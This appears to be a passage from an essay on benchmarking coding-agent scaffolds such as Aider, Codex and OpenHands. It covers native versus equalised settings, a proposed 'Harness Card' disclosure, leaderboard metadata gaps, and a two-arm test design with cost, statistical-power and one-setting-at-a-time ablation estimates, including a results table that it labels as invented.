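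Vats and Golev extend the argument to budget limits. They left OpenCode without the turn limit that the other two scaffolds had because they regard the budget controls a scaffold exposes as "part of the scaffold being studied, not nuisance parameters to equalize".

This makes sense if a user of OpenCode would have no such limit either. But the limit was missing because the test software couldn't set one, so the difference may reflect that software more than OpenCode. Their shared system prompt also fits poorly with the argument, since a scaffold's own prompt is just as much a part of the product. It would be more consistent to keep the settings an ordinary user would get and equalise those that exist only because of the test.

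Native settings aren't always the best, either. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Qwen team found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.3% or 58.4% in Terminus-2, depending on the tool format, and 53.9% in Claude Code. The team's Qwen3-Coder-Next scored up to 36.2% in Terminus-2 but only 25.8% in Qwen Code, the team's own scaffold. Time limits might explain some of these gaps, since they favour faster scaffolds.

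An evaluator can instead tune each agent separately, using the same number of trial runs for each and tasks kept out of the final test. *Agentic Harness Engineering* found that a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 at high effort helped other models more than it helped GPT-5.4 at two other effort levels. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5% and a small Gemini model from 36.5% to 41.6%, while GPT-5.4 at the other effort levels gained only 2.3 points. These gains were measured on the same Terminal-Bench tasks used for tuning, so the scaffold may have been fitted to the tasks rather than to any model.

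The standard objection to comparing agents with their own settings is that it doesn't separate the causes of a difference in results. This may not matter to someone choosing between Codex and Aider, but it matters to a developer who wants to improve Aider.

### Publishing the configuration

Zhang and colleagues argue that disclosure matters more than uniformity. Any standard scaffold has choices built in that suit some models better, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their scaffolds different. Locking the scaffold also hides gains that come from improving it. They would let evaluators lock the scaffold or vary it systematically, as long as they publish a "Harness Card" with seven layers. The right-hand column shows the entries for the most elaborate scaffold in their own experiment:

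| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Environment, file and network access, limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Available tools, their descriptions and error messages | Only relevant tools, with short descriptions |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, with older steps summarised |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule and retries | Three attempts, and a return to earlier checkpoints |
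| Observability | Logs and other records | Full logs and the last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Tests, self-checks and output checks | Self-checks and detection of unusual behaviour |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The card covers most differences between Aider, Codex and OpenHands, but it omits the scaffold's version, the reasoning effort, the temperature and the number of times the evaluator reran failed attempts, all of which can change a result. Adding them would take only a few more lines.

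Public leaderboards often record much less. When Liu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, only 61 of its 134 entries had a single usable model tag, and they had to infer the scaffold from each submission's name. They ask for standard fields for the model, scaffold, scaffold version, number of attempts and any changes to the test software. Bulut still found no standard form for model and scaffold names in data from November, and also asks for the scaffold version and attempt budget.

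Practice is better elsewhere but still incomplete. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists the effort level with each model and scaffold, and Terminal-Bench calls for a fixed number of attempts. But neither Liu and colleagues' list nor Bulut's includes reasoning effort, so a leaderboard that adopted either could still mix runs at "low" and "max" effort without labeling them.

Disclosure doesn't separate the causes of a gap, though. A company could also try 20 scaffolds and publish the most flattering result with an accurate card. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not prevent this. It would help if the company reported how many configurations it tried.

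### A two-arm test of Aider, Codex and OpenHands

For these three scaffolds, an evaluator could run one model under equal settings and again under native settings. MT-Sec has only the first of these. The test below uses single requests, so no script has to play the user over several turns:

| Setting | Equalised arm | Native arm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files | Same pre-made files, no new files allowed | Empty folder, no rule about files |
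| Prompt | Shared working instructions added for every agent | Task text and the scaffold's own prompt |
| Optional features, such as Aider's repository map | Off | Makers' defaults |
| Approvals | Every action accepted | Each scaffold's own unattended mode |
| Reasoning effort | Same label | Scaffold's default |

Temperature would be a sixth setting if the model lets users change it. Everything else stays the same in both arms, including the model version, the hidden tests, the container and the network rule. If the tests require particular file names, the task text must include them in both arms. A generous spending limit at a shared gateway would let the evaluator plot score against cost afterwards.

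With 100 tasks and three runs of each in both arms on all three scaffolds, the test takes 1,800 runs. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply 12 to 24 cents per run, so the test would cost about $216 to $432. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged $17.61 per task at xhigh effort on the long DeepSWE tasks, and at that price the same test would cost nearly $32,000.

Here is an invented set of results:

| Scaffold | Equalised | Native | Change |
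|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 44% | 46% | +2 |
| Codex | 45% | 57% | +12 |
| OpenHands | 43% | 52% | +9 |

In the equalised arm, Codex leads Aider by 1 point, so the two perform about equally under these controls. In the native arm, Codex leads by 11 points. That makes it the better product for this model, but the result doesn't explain why. The last column shows how much the controls together changed each scaffold's score. Codex lost 12 points and Aider lost 2, so the controls reduced Codex's lead by 10 points. If all three scaffolds had lost the same number of points, the controls wouldn't have affected the comparison.

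A test of this size can detect only large differences. If, as in the earlier MT-Sec example, two agents get different outcomes on 20% of tasks and half of that variance comes from chance differences between runs, the standard error of a gap within one arm is about 3.7 points. A true gap would need to be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. (Liu and colleagues calculate about 17 points for 100 tasks when the comparison isn't paired.) The change in a gap between the two arms is less certain, with a standard error of about 5 points if the arms vary independently, so the invented 10-point change would just miss statistical significance.

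Spreading the same 1,800 runs over 300 tasks, with one run per task in each arm, would reduce each arm's standard error from 3.7 to 2.6 points. Three runs per task make the most sense when good tasks are scarce, or in a pilot for a larger test.

An OpenAI model is probably the easiest to run in all three scaffolds, but OpenAI may have trained it in Codex. Repeating both arms with another company's model would take another 1,800 runs and show whether Codex's lead depends on any such training.

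### Releasing one control at a time

To find out which of the five settings caused a change, the evaluator can start from the equalised arm, switch one setting to its native value and leave the other four alone. Doing this for every setting and scaffold takes 5 × 3 × 100 × 3 = 4,500 more runs. Each result has its own interpretation:

- **Starting files:** a rise means the supplied layout was holding the agent back. A fall means it was making up for trouble with creating files, which is likely for Aider.
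- **Prompt:** a rise means the shared instructions were getting in the way of the scaffold's own.
- **Optional features:** the change is what those features add on these tasks. Aider's repository map might add little in a nearly empty folder and more in a large project.
- **Approvals:** Aider should be affected most, because its unattended mode declines shell commands. OpenHands approves everything in both arms, so any change in its score is chance, which gives the evaluator a useful check on the noise.
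- **Reasoning effort:** if the scaffolds have the same default, this shows whether they benefit equally from a different level. If their defaults differ, it shows only what each default adds.

Suppose that lifting the file rule raises Codex from 45% to 51% and lowers Aider from 44% to 42%. The rule was then lowering Codex's score by 6 points and raising Aider's by 2, which accounts for 8 of the 10 points that the equal settings hid.

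The separate effects may not add up to the full difference between the arms. For example, more reasoning might help Codex only when it can also create files, and releasing either setting alone wouldn't reveal this. The evaluator can check by starting from the native arm and imposing one control at a time. If the file rule also lowers Codex's score by about 6 points there, its effect doesn't depend much on the other settings. A much larger drop would mean that the rule also limits what Codex can gain from its other native settings.
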